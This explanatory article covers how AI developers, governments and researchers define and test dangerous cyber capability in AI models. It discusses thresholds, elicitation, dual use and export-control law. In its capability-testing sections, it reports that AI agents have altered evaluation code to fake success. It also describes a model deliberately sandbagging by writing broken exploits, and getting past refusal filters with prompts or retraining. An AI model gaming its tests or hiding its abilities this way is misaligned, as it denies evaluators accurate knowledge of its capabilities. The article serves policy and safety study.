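# What counts as a dangerous cyber capability in AI

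## Cyber capability and what depends on calling it dangerous

In AI policy, an AI model has a dangerous cyber capability if it can break into, disrupt or spy on computer systems well enough to call for special precautions. The models in question are mostly general-purpose. Companies train them on huge quantities of text and computer code, and they can then write programs, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A model can become useful for attacks without its developer intending it, because learning to read and write code also gives it some skill at spotting the mistakes in code that attackers depend on.

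Companies and governments set different thresholds for when a cyber capability counts as dangerous, and these thresholds determine who may use some of the most capable models.

### An attack from start to finish

Suppose a hospital runs a program that outside doctors use to send in files, and a programming mistake lets a stranger with no account make the program follow the stranger's instructions. The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what the owner does not permit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. The flaw is called a zero-day while the people who could fix it do not know about it, and so is an exploit for it. Once they find out, they write a patch, a correction that the hospital must then install. Until it does, the flaw stays open, and more people now know about it. Many hospitals are not hardened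 targets, meaning ones that patch promptly, give each employee only the access the job requires, and watch their networks for odd behaviour.

Getting in is only one step of an attack, and security specialists call the whole sequence a "kill chain". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) advises the Forum's members, who are leading AI developers, to write one out for each threat they consider. Here the attacker first learns what software the hospital uses, a step called reconnaissance, then finds a vulnerability, prepares an exploit and enters. The file program holds little of value, so the attacker has to move, without the security staff noticing, to the machines that store patient records, then copy or lock the records and demand money. An end-to-end attack includes all of these steps.

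An attack of this kind fails if any one stage fails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. For example, a hypothetical attacker with an 80% chance at each of four stages and a 10% chance at a fifth would succeed about 4% of the time. If a model raised the fifth stage to 80%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%, but if it made one of the other stages certain, the overall chance would rise only to about 5%. How much a model's help matters therefore depends on which stage was holding the attacker back, and the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to look specifically for these bottlenecks.

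Defenders do much of the same work. The program's makers, or a security firm the hospital hires, also search for the flaw and may write an exploit to prove the flaw is real before writing the patch.

### Where the phrase came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and much-cited use of "dangerous capabilities" in AI policy. Its twenty-one authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and nonprofits. They asked developers to test new models separately for the ability to cause extreme harm and for the propensity to cause it, meaning a tendency to put their abilities to harmful use. They called the abilities in the first test "dangerous capabilities".

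They listed nine capabilities, including deception, weapons acquisition and "cyber-offense". Cyber-offense included discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, evading detection, and slipping subtle bugs into software while working as a coding assistant. The list covers most stages of the hospital attack. However, it names kinds of skill without specifying how much of each a model must have, so a model that finds one trivial flaw in a student's homework can, to some degree, discover vulnerabilities.

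A rule of thumb was supposed to settle how much capability counts as dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the rule sets aside how likely misuse is, it is cautious, and a developer can apply it before knowing who the users will be.

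In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, then based a proposal for regulation on the idea. They defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They conceded that it was not clear where to draw the line, and said their definition was not yet precise enough for a regulator to use.

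At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments took up the question of where to draw the line. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", according to the text in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would meet them, take input from trusted actors such as its home government, and check how close its models are to reaching them. If a company cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the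 model at all.

The signatories, however, may choose to define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. That freedom partly explains why the thresholds they later wrote are so hard to compare. The day after the companies signed, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

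### What follows from the label

Once a developer decides that a model's cyber capability is dangerous, the mildest response is to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering them out. A stronger one is to restrict who gets access. Anthropic did both in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two versions, as described in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The public received Fable 5, with restrictions on cybersecurity work, while selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, with some of those restrictions lifted. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that two months earlier the company had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had the technology.

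Besides restricting access to a model, developers tighten security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals a copy can bypass the restrictions and remove the safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues suggested isolating the machines that run risky models, closely controlling their network connections, and requiring two people to authorise any change to the infrastructure.

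Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to respond to worrying test results by postponing a planned training run, or pausing one under way, while they study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. The most extreme response is the halt that the Seoul signatories promised. Not every company has written that promise into its own policy. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which nine of twelve published policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

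Governments also attach consequences to dangerous cyber capability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asked for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government access to certain models for up to thirty days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber capability, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that the order gives federal agencies wide discretion over which cyber capabilities trigger the designation.

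Later that month, the government took a far harsher measure outside the voluntary scheme. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as Gold reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026). The company believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the danger. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

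### The cost of a wrong call

If the threshold for a dangerous capability is set too high, a developer may release a model that helps people break into hospitals. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. They are good evidence that attackers find these systems useful, but weaker evidence of how much the systems added, since nobody knows what the same people would have managed with other tools.

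If the threshold for calling a cyber capability dangerous is too low, defenders lose access to useful tools. In April 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and patching a flaw stops every attacker who would have used it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that automated vulnerability discovery might help defence more than attack, provided that defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Strict safeguards hinder that defensive work. According to Gold, Anthropic said users had complained that the cyber restrictions on its newest models were too tight. The nineteen-day shutdown also affected far more than security work. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks build on such models, and that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could switch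 off a critical supplier.

One of the two errors is easier to see than the other. People notice a ransom note, but when a flaw stays open because a hospital's security contractor could not get a straight answer from a model, nothing shows that this was the cause. This difference probably pushes public argument towards restriction, regardless of which error does more harm.

Timing makes the choice harder. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report for this problem: early precautions may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make a remedy impossible. For cyber capability, the risk of waiting depends heavily on how a developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own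 servers can withdraw it in an evening, as Anthropic did, but no company can recall copies of weights it has published.

### Why there is no agreed line

There is no agreed standard for what counts as a dangerous cyber capability. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that "no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds has been published" for severe risks from frontier AI, including cyber risks. Six months later, Anterola and colleagues found that the main companies' thresholds differed substantially in scope, precision and the kinds of risk they covered. The US government finished a framework for testing new models by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot use any threshold it may contain. De Mooy contrasts this with older export controls on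 encryption, where the government published a threshold for key length in bits and kept only its assessment methods secret.

Cyber capability has no obvious equivalent of key length, and five questions stand in the way of finding one.

A model's test results depend on how hard the testers try. The UK's AI Security Institute capped the computing budget in its 2026 tests, and its researchers said that without the cap, success rates would have risen too high for their measure to work, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Whether the capped or uncapped result counts as the model's "real" capability is partly a matter of definition.

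A contractor defending a hospital and an extortionist planning an attack may both ask a model to find the same flaw in a file program. If no test can separate skill at attack from skill at defence, a threshold for dangerous skill is also a threshold for useful skill.

Anthropic complained in June that other public models could find the same flaws. This argument is about what the model added, and it succeeds only if existing tools are the right comparison.

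How dangerous a cyber capability is depends on who uses it and against whom. A novice gains something different from a model than an intelligence service does, and a neglected network is easier to break into than a hardened one. The AI Security Institute's tests included simulated break-ins of up to 32 steps, but the institute said its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

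Thresholds for how much harm counts also differ. Shevlane and colleagues put the start of extreme harm at around tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California and New York laws that Anterola and colleagues cite set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 potential deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in potential damage. The dollar thresholds are at least a hundredfold apart.

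## What it means for a model to have a capability

A threshold for dangerous cyber capability is useful only if testers can establish what a model can do. A capability is what a model can do when a person, or the model itself acting as an agent that chooses its own next steps, tries to get it done. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification of skills from a company that tests AI models, defines a cyber capability as the ability to apply knowledge to achieve a goal. A model that can write a good essay on how intruders move through a hospital's network has the knowledge, but it has the capability only if it can get from the file program to the patient records. Irregular also separates a skill from the setting in which someone uses it. Reconnaissance before an attack differs greatly from reconnaissance inside a network, and a model may be good at only one of them.

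### Ability and performance

Testers observe a model's performance, which is what it did on one occasion under particular conditions. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability competence. Performance can occur without competence, and competence without performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

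A model's test score can overstate or understate its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a test on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in which AI agents found write-ups online that contained the exact answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite an apparent decline in GPT-4's coding between two updates, which arose because the scoring rule mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

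### Propensity and risk

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test a model's propensities separately from its capabilities. They had harmful tendencies in mind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of its own model, uses "propensity" more broadly, for the behaviours a model may show while completing its tasks.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity in mathematical form. For capability they use a standard formula from the theory of testing:

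P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of success on a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds about 12%.

Too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, but a model with too much appetite for risk takes the 1% chance, and one with too little takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves like those above, one rising and one falling, to get a curve that peaks over an ideal range. They tested six families of language models, pushing each model's propensities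 in both directions, and predicted its behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. The propensities they chose, such as a preference for red over blue, had nothing to do with hacking. But an agent skilled enough to cross a hospital's network could still fail because it stops at the first warning or sets off every alarm.

A model's general ability is a weak predictor of how it will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that includes a cyber domain, found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' general ability and their safety scores.

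*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against people, grants that a capability creates some risk even if the model has no tendency to use it. It considers this risk to be of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring about a model that might turn on its developer, but much less so about misuse, since a fully compliant model would also follow an extortionist's instructions.

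EU law defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a model's capability is only one of the things that affect them. A very capable model on an isolated machine may pose less risk than a mediocre one that has the passwords to a power company. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the law, also has them consider a model's propensities and what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as "affordances", roughly the opportunities that a model's surroundings give it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a narrow ability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can add up to effective action.

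### Would it succeed if it tried?

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. This engineering definition is useful to developers who want to find weak spots and repair them with more training data, but it is poorly suited to safety tests. A model that has learnt to refuse every request for an exploit shows a stable pattern of producing none, even though it may still be able to write them.

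An older approach in philosophy explains ability with a conditional. In the simplest version, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two well-known counterexamples. In the first, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She has the ability to sink it, even though it is false that she would have sunk it if she tried. In the second, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with such a horror of red sweets that he cannot bring himself to choose one. He lacks the ability to take a red sweet, even though he would take one if he chose to.

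Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to AI models. They think most practitioners already hold that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. This definition handles the golfer correctly, since he sinks most such putts, but it also counts success by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Real tests have the same weakness. BERT, an early language model, scored well on judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

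Harding and Sharadin say a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds, across a range of test questions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing each next word and the software around the model.

Being "directed at the task" replaces trying, and it requires no will or awareness. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for it using only the model's behaviour. Suppose a tester asks a model to find the flaw in the hospital's file program. The model's answer should change if the tester repairs the flaw, but stay the same if the tester only renames some variables. A model that passes both checks counts as trying, even if its answer is wrong. A model that recites a published report of the flaw will probably fail, because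 it will still name the flaw after the repair. The tester discards outputs that fail the checks and counts successes among the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably in even one set of conditions.

Throwing outputs away can make a model look more reliable than it is. If the model gives up on all the difficult programs, for example, the tester keeps only its answers on the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts but do not say how narrow is too narrow. They also concede that the checks do not work for some very specific abilities, because any change to the input matters. Writing an exploit for one version of one program is probably such an ability.

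A more troubling objection for safety testing is that a model's behaviour never settles which explanation of it is best. A model that deliberately wrote a slightly broken exploit could respond to both kinds of change exactly as a model that had tried and failed would, and the tester would record an honest failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU code requires testing methods that minimise deception by the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings, but this is more a research programme than a procedure a developer can run before a release.

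### Five hard cases

A model that succeeds at a task only once in a thousand attempts can still have a dangerous capability, because it can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 63% after a thousand attempts and over 99% after five thousand. Whether such a low success rate amounts to an ability depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success and can fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can retry indefinitely, so a one-in-a-thousand success rate is enough. Inside a hospital's network, the first failure may alert the security staff. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

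A model can succeed at a task without having the ability to do it. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program that picks every word at random. It could in principle write a working exploit, but it has no ability to do so, because nothing it writes is directed at the task and a working exploit would take absurdly long to appear.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only "some" background conditions and puts no limit on their cost. Read literally, it means that a model has the capability even if it needs a hundred million dollars' worth of computing to break into a hardened target. They also recognise a narrower kind of ability, which is relative to the setting in which people will use the model, and safety policy has moved towards it. The EU code, as the Future of Life Institute reports, calls for testing to match the resources of likely misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier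 Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from one developer and criticises it for leaving unclear what resources it assumes attackers have. Without that figure, nobody can tell which budgets count, and any figure will soon be out of date because the price of computing falls.

A model's need for tools should not count against it, since human experts also need a computer to hack. But it can be hard to tell whether a tool lets the model use its skill or replaces that skill. A model that finds a flaw using a program for inspecting code has used its own skill, whereas one that runs a finished exploit has shown only that it can run programs. The requirement that success not be a coincidence helps separate these cases. Harding and Sharadin use it to exclude prompts in which the model merely repeats an answer that the user supplied, and giving the model a ready-made exploit is much like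 supplying the answer.

**An ability that further training would unlock.** Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a different model, so strictly speaking the original lacked the ability. They add that if only a little extra training brings the ability out, this is evidence that the original already had it, and they suggest measuring how hidden an ability is by the computing needed to reveal it. This scale has no natural cutoff, since with enough training almost any model could acquire almost any skill. Whether to count such abilities matters most for models with published weights, because anyone with enough computing power can train them further.

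Developers commonly train models to refuse requests by having people compare outputs and rewarding the ones they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts a task, not how well it performs when it does. They point out that further training easily undoes the refusals and that suitable prompts get around them. A model that refuses 99 requests for an exploit but writes a good one on the hundredth therefore has the capability.

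A model that refuses perfectly, so that no prompt could ever make it try, raises the same problem as Lehrer's red sweets. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional then has a definite truth value. As a possible repair, they borrow from other philosophers the requirement that some action practically available to the model would bring about the result. Another approach treats abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that it has some of the same problems. The puzzle matters less in practice than it seems to, because someone who has stolen the weights and can retrain the model may still be able to remove a refusal that withstands every prompt.

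### Which thing do the testers judge?

"The model" can mean the trained weights, the weights working with tools, or a product that customers use through a website with filters. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes an AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as interfaces and content filters. It also notes that the same filter can count as part of the system or as an outside control on it, depending on where one draws the boundary.

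In a hypothetical example, a company uses the same model weights to run ten attacks on a simulated network.

| What the testers judge | Attacks completed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, able only to write text | 0 of 10 | Lacks the capability |
| The model with a command line and software that feeds results back to it | 6 of 10 | Has it |
| The product, with a filter that blocks requests for attacks | 0 of 10 | Lacks it |
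| The product, after a tester finds a way past the filter | 6 of 10 | Has it |

Harding and Sharadin attribute capabilities to the weights and the model's basic design, and treat everything else as background conditions. Their definition requires success under only one favourable set of conditions, so the success with a command line shows that the weights have the capability. They are therefore not committed to the verdict in the top row, since judging the bare model does not require testing it without tools. A perfect filter likewise only masks the ability, so the model still has it even though the product does not.

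On one view, the boundary between a model and its surroundings is a convention, and whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can be treated as part of the model. For security, this idea extends naturally to asking what an attacker can change. A customer on a website can change the prompt and little else, so for that attacker any filter is part of what should be tested. A thief with a copy of the weights can remove the filter and add any tools, so only the weights stay fixed.

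The EU code applies to models rather than systems, but signatories must consider, as far as they can foresee, the software that people may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. This is a sensible compromise, though two developers who foresee different conditions could reach different conclusions about similar models.

When a capability threshold determines whether a model needs safeguards, there is a strong reason to test the model without them. If a filter hides the capability, the developer can conclude that the model needs no filter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind avoids this mistake. The company tests a model without safeguards to learn whether it could cause severe harm, adds safeguards if it could, and then attacks the protected version to see whether the safeguards hold.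 OpenAI's earlier policy also called for tests without safeguards, but it relied on rerunning the capability tests with safeguards in place to verify that they worked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's newer policy, calls that check inadequate, because safeguards usually work when a user simply asks a question and fail when someone tries to defeat them.

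### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test shows that a model did not succeed under the conditions the testers tried. Those conditions depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation can make a model seem less able than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists several causes, including conflicts between a model and the software around it, ambiguous instructions and rigid scoring. An attacker with more time might avoid all of these problems. Shah and colleagues therefore call it naive to conclude from their own failure to cause harm with a model that outsiders would fail too.

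OpenAI's policy describes the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This holds only if the successes are real. Agents have sometimes altered the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done, and a score inflated in this way does not establish even a lower bound on the model's capability.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a safety margin can supply one, and criticises OpenAI for not mentioning such a margin. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% on some test and the model scores 30%. If the developer estimates that better elicitation could add at most 15 points, the model stays below the threshold. If the estimate is 25 points, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

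Part of the margin for error in a capability test is statistical. A model that fails a hundred independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a patient attacker can do a lot with a rate of only one in a thousand. Repeating the test narrows this uncertainty but doesn't show what the model could have done with a better prompt or tool. To estimate that, a developer has to rely on judgement or on how much earlier models improved after outsiders had worked with them for some months.

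A developer can reach three different findings about a capability: the model has it, the model lacks it, or the developer cannot rule it out. A convincing demonstration, repeated often enough to exclude luck, can establish that a model has a capability. To establish that it lacks one, the developer must argue that no method available to an attacker would bring it out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows what such an argument could look like for cyber attacks. The developer breaks the main claim into increasingly specific claims and supports each with evidence. If the argument has a gap, the developer cannot rule the capability out. This finding reflects the state of the evidence, so a poor test can lead to it even when the model lacks the capability.

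A developer may have good reason to treat a "cannot rule out" finding like a finding that the model can carry out an attack. The EU code appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-6 Astra on a "cannot rule out" finding. But such a finding is not proof that the model can carry out the attack, only that the testers don't know whether it can.

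## Whether attack can be told apart from defence

Once testers have established what a model can do, its developer still has to decide whether that ability is dangerous or useful. The usual answer is both, because cyber skills are dual use, meaning they serve harmful and legitimate purposes. For some skills, nobody can draw a line between attack and defence, but some people go too far and conclude that this is true of all cyber skills.

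### The dual-use argument

The argument is that finding flaws is neither an offensive nor a defensive skill in itself, because defenders must find flaws to fix them, and finding a flaw is the same act whoever does it.

The first premise is true of the hospital's file program, since nobody can patch a mistake that nobody has noticed. Some kinds of defence don't require knowledge of a particular flaw. The hospital can limit what each employee's account can open, or pay someone to rewrite the program in a language that rules out whole classes of mistake. But a good deal of defence does depend on finding flaws, which is all the argument requires of this premise.

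A security contractor and an extortionist who examine the file program look for the same mistake in the same code, and the same report from a model would help either of them. But the program's makers have its source code, the text that programmers write and read, while an intruder often has only a connection to the running program. Skill at finding flaws without source code is therefore more useful to outsiders than to makers. After its own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Even this skill has legitimate uses, because companies hire testers to attack them from outside.

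The skill can still be dangerous if both premises are true. Even if an act is the same whoever performs it, attackers may gain more from it than defenders, and the worst users may do serious damage. The argument does imply that any restriction on finding flaws also hinders defenders. It also implies that a capability test cannot separate the two uses, since a model that finds a planted flaw has shown a skill that both sides want.

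People often apply the argument about finding flaws to cyber skills in general, but whether it holds depends on the skill.

### From finding a bug to destroying data

The argument is strongest for finding bugs. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the June shutdown, it published an account of the model's cyber safeguards. The account cites a long-held view among security specialists that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic adds that attackers sometimes benefit, because they can build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

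The next step is to prove that somebody could exploit the bug. Defenders have a good reason to do this, because large programs contain many bugs and many of them are harmless. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) point out in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”* that a working exploit is conclusive proof that a bug matters, which helps developers decide what to fix first. They describe research on software that writes exploits automatically. An ordinary verification tool checks that a program always meets a given definition of safety. An exploit generator uses the same mathematics to look for a path through the program on which an attacker could take control. If it finds one, the resulting exploit proves to the developer that the bug matters, but it can also be used in an attack.

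Such a proof has to work only once, on the researcher's own machine, whereas an attacker wants an exploit that works nearly every time, on other people's machines, with their protections switched on. Making an exploit reliable can take a lot of extra work, which is of little use to a developer who only needs to know which bug to fix. But penetration testers, whom companies pay to simulate attacks, do need exploits that work, and so do the people who design general protections. Bratus and colleagues give the example of an attack technique that assembles malicious instructions from fragments of the target's own code. The first defences against it did not allow for attackers automating the search for fragments, and software makers could not properly test their defences until researchers built tools that automated it.

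Staying hidden in a network has even fewer legitimate uses. Red teams, specialists hired by an organisation to simulate attacks on it, hide from its security staff to test whether the alarms work. Most other defenders do not need to hide on a network they run.

Defenders have almost no reason to destroy data. A hospital that wants to rehearse its recovery, for example, can wipe a copy instead of the original. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, consider a request to connect to a remote Windows machine and encrypt one of its system folders. They rate the benefit to defenders as negligible and say that legitimate users almost never do this.

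The argument weakens along this series because its first premise becomes less true. Defenders have to find flaws, often have to prove them, sometimes need reliable exploits, and hardly ever need to destroy anything. The second premise holds throughout, since encrypting a disk is the same operation whether the purpose is backup or extortion. The destructive step may take less skill than any other. An intruder with administrator access can delete files with ordinary commands, so a threshold for the ability to delete files would catch every model that can manage a computer. Reliable exploits and stealth are better candidates for a dangerous-capability threshold, because the skills are rare and the people with an honest need for them are few enough to identify.

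### Drawing the line by function

Defining dangerous software by what it does avoids the need to guess anyone's purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, tried this in 2013. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that should need a government licence for export, although the lists don't bind a country until it writes them into its own law. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France proposed adding "intrusion software" to the lists after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with programs bought from Western companies.

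The definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this description. The Arrangement listed the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. As Bratus and colleagues understood it, the aim was to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious code while requiring companies that sold spying toolkits to get a licence.

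They thought both halves of this scheme failed. The definition was too broad because it described basic operations that honest programs also perform. For example, software that repairs a server while it is running may have to search the memory for components that a security feature has placed at random. Under a literal reading, this defeats a protection. The definition exempted some finished products, such as debuggers, which programmers use to look for mistakes in running code. But a debugger contains a part that diverts a program's execution, and a judge might decide that this part was no longer a debugger if it was distributed without its windows and menus. The half about generating and operating intrusion software was worse, in their view, because security research advances by automating what people once did by hand. The exploit generators that developers use to decide which bugs to fix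 would have needed a licence.

A year later one of them made a deeper objection. The definition was meant to judge software without reference to anyone's intentions, but Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, argued that the word "standard" made it depend on them. Nothing in a program's code marks one path as the standard one. The phrase can only mean what the programmers wanted the program to do, and they may not have written that down or may disagree about it. It cannot mean what the program usually does, because programs have to handle rare events correctly and some contain features that people have almost forgotten. In some cases developers declared such a feature a flaw only after attackers had found a use for it, more than twenty years later. Bratus concluded that intrusion software was whatever makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, which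 also describes most patches.

The United States faced these objections when it proposed to adopt the control in 2015. It received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many said that the rule covered more than intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple research. Hinck reports that companies would have needed licences to export commercial penetration-testing tools, and might have needed one to send an exploit to a foreign national. The government withdrew the proposal and tried to renegotiate the control with the other members. It failed in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017.

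The revised text controls software specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old text covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with it. It exempts software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or operator. Most importantly, it exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, though governments may still check that the exemption applies. This last exemption depends on why the technology is shared rather than on what it does. A researcher can now send details of how to exploit the hospital's file program across a border without a licence to report the flaw to the program's makers, but may need one to sell the same details to a spyware company.

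The control was still on the list in December 2025. A government official interviewed for *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) said that it covers transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure. The guide also reports continuing worries that the control catches penetration testing, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) found many difficult problems left after the revision. The definition would probably also miss general-purpose AI models, because nobody "specially designed" them to defeat protections, even though it covers some of the exploits they can write.

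### Drawing the line by intent

Criminal law can make purpose part of the offence. One example is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. It requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into computers, if the accused also intends it to be used for such an offence. The article exempts the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of much of Article 6.

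The treaty's explanatory report describes the word "primarily" as a compromise. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove this. They also rejected covering every tool that can be used for crime, because guilt would then have depended only on the accused's state of mind. The wording they chose excludes most dual-use tools.

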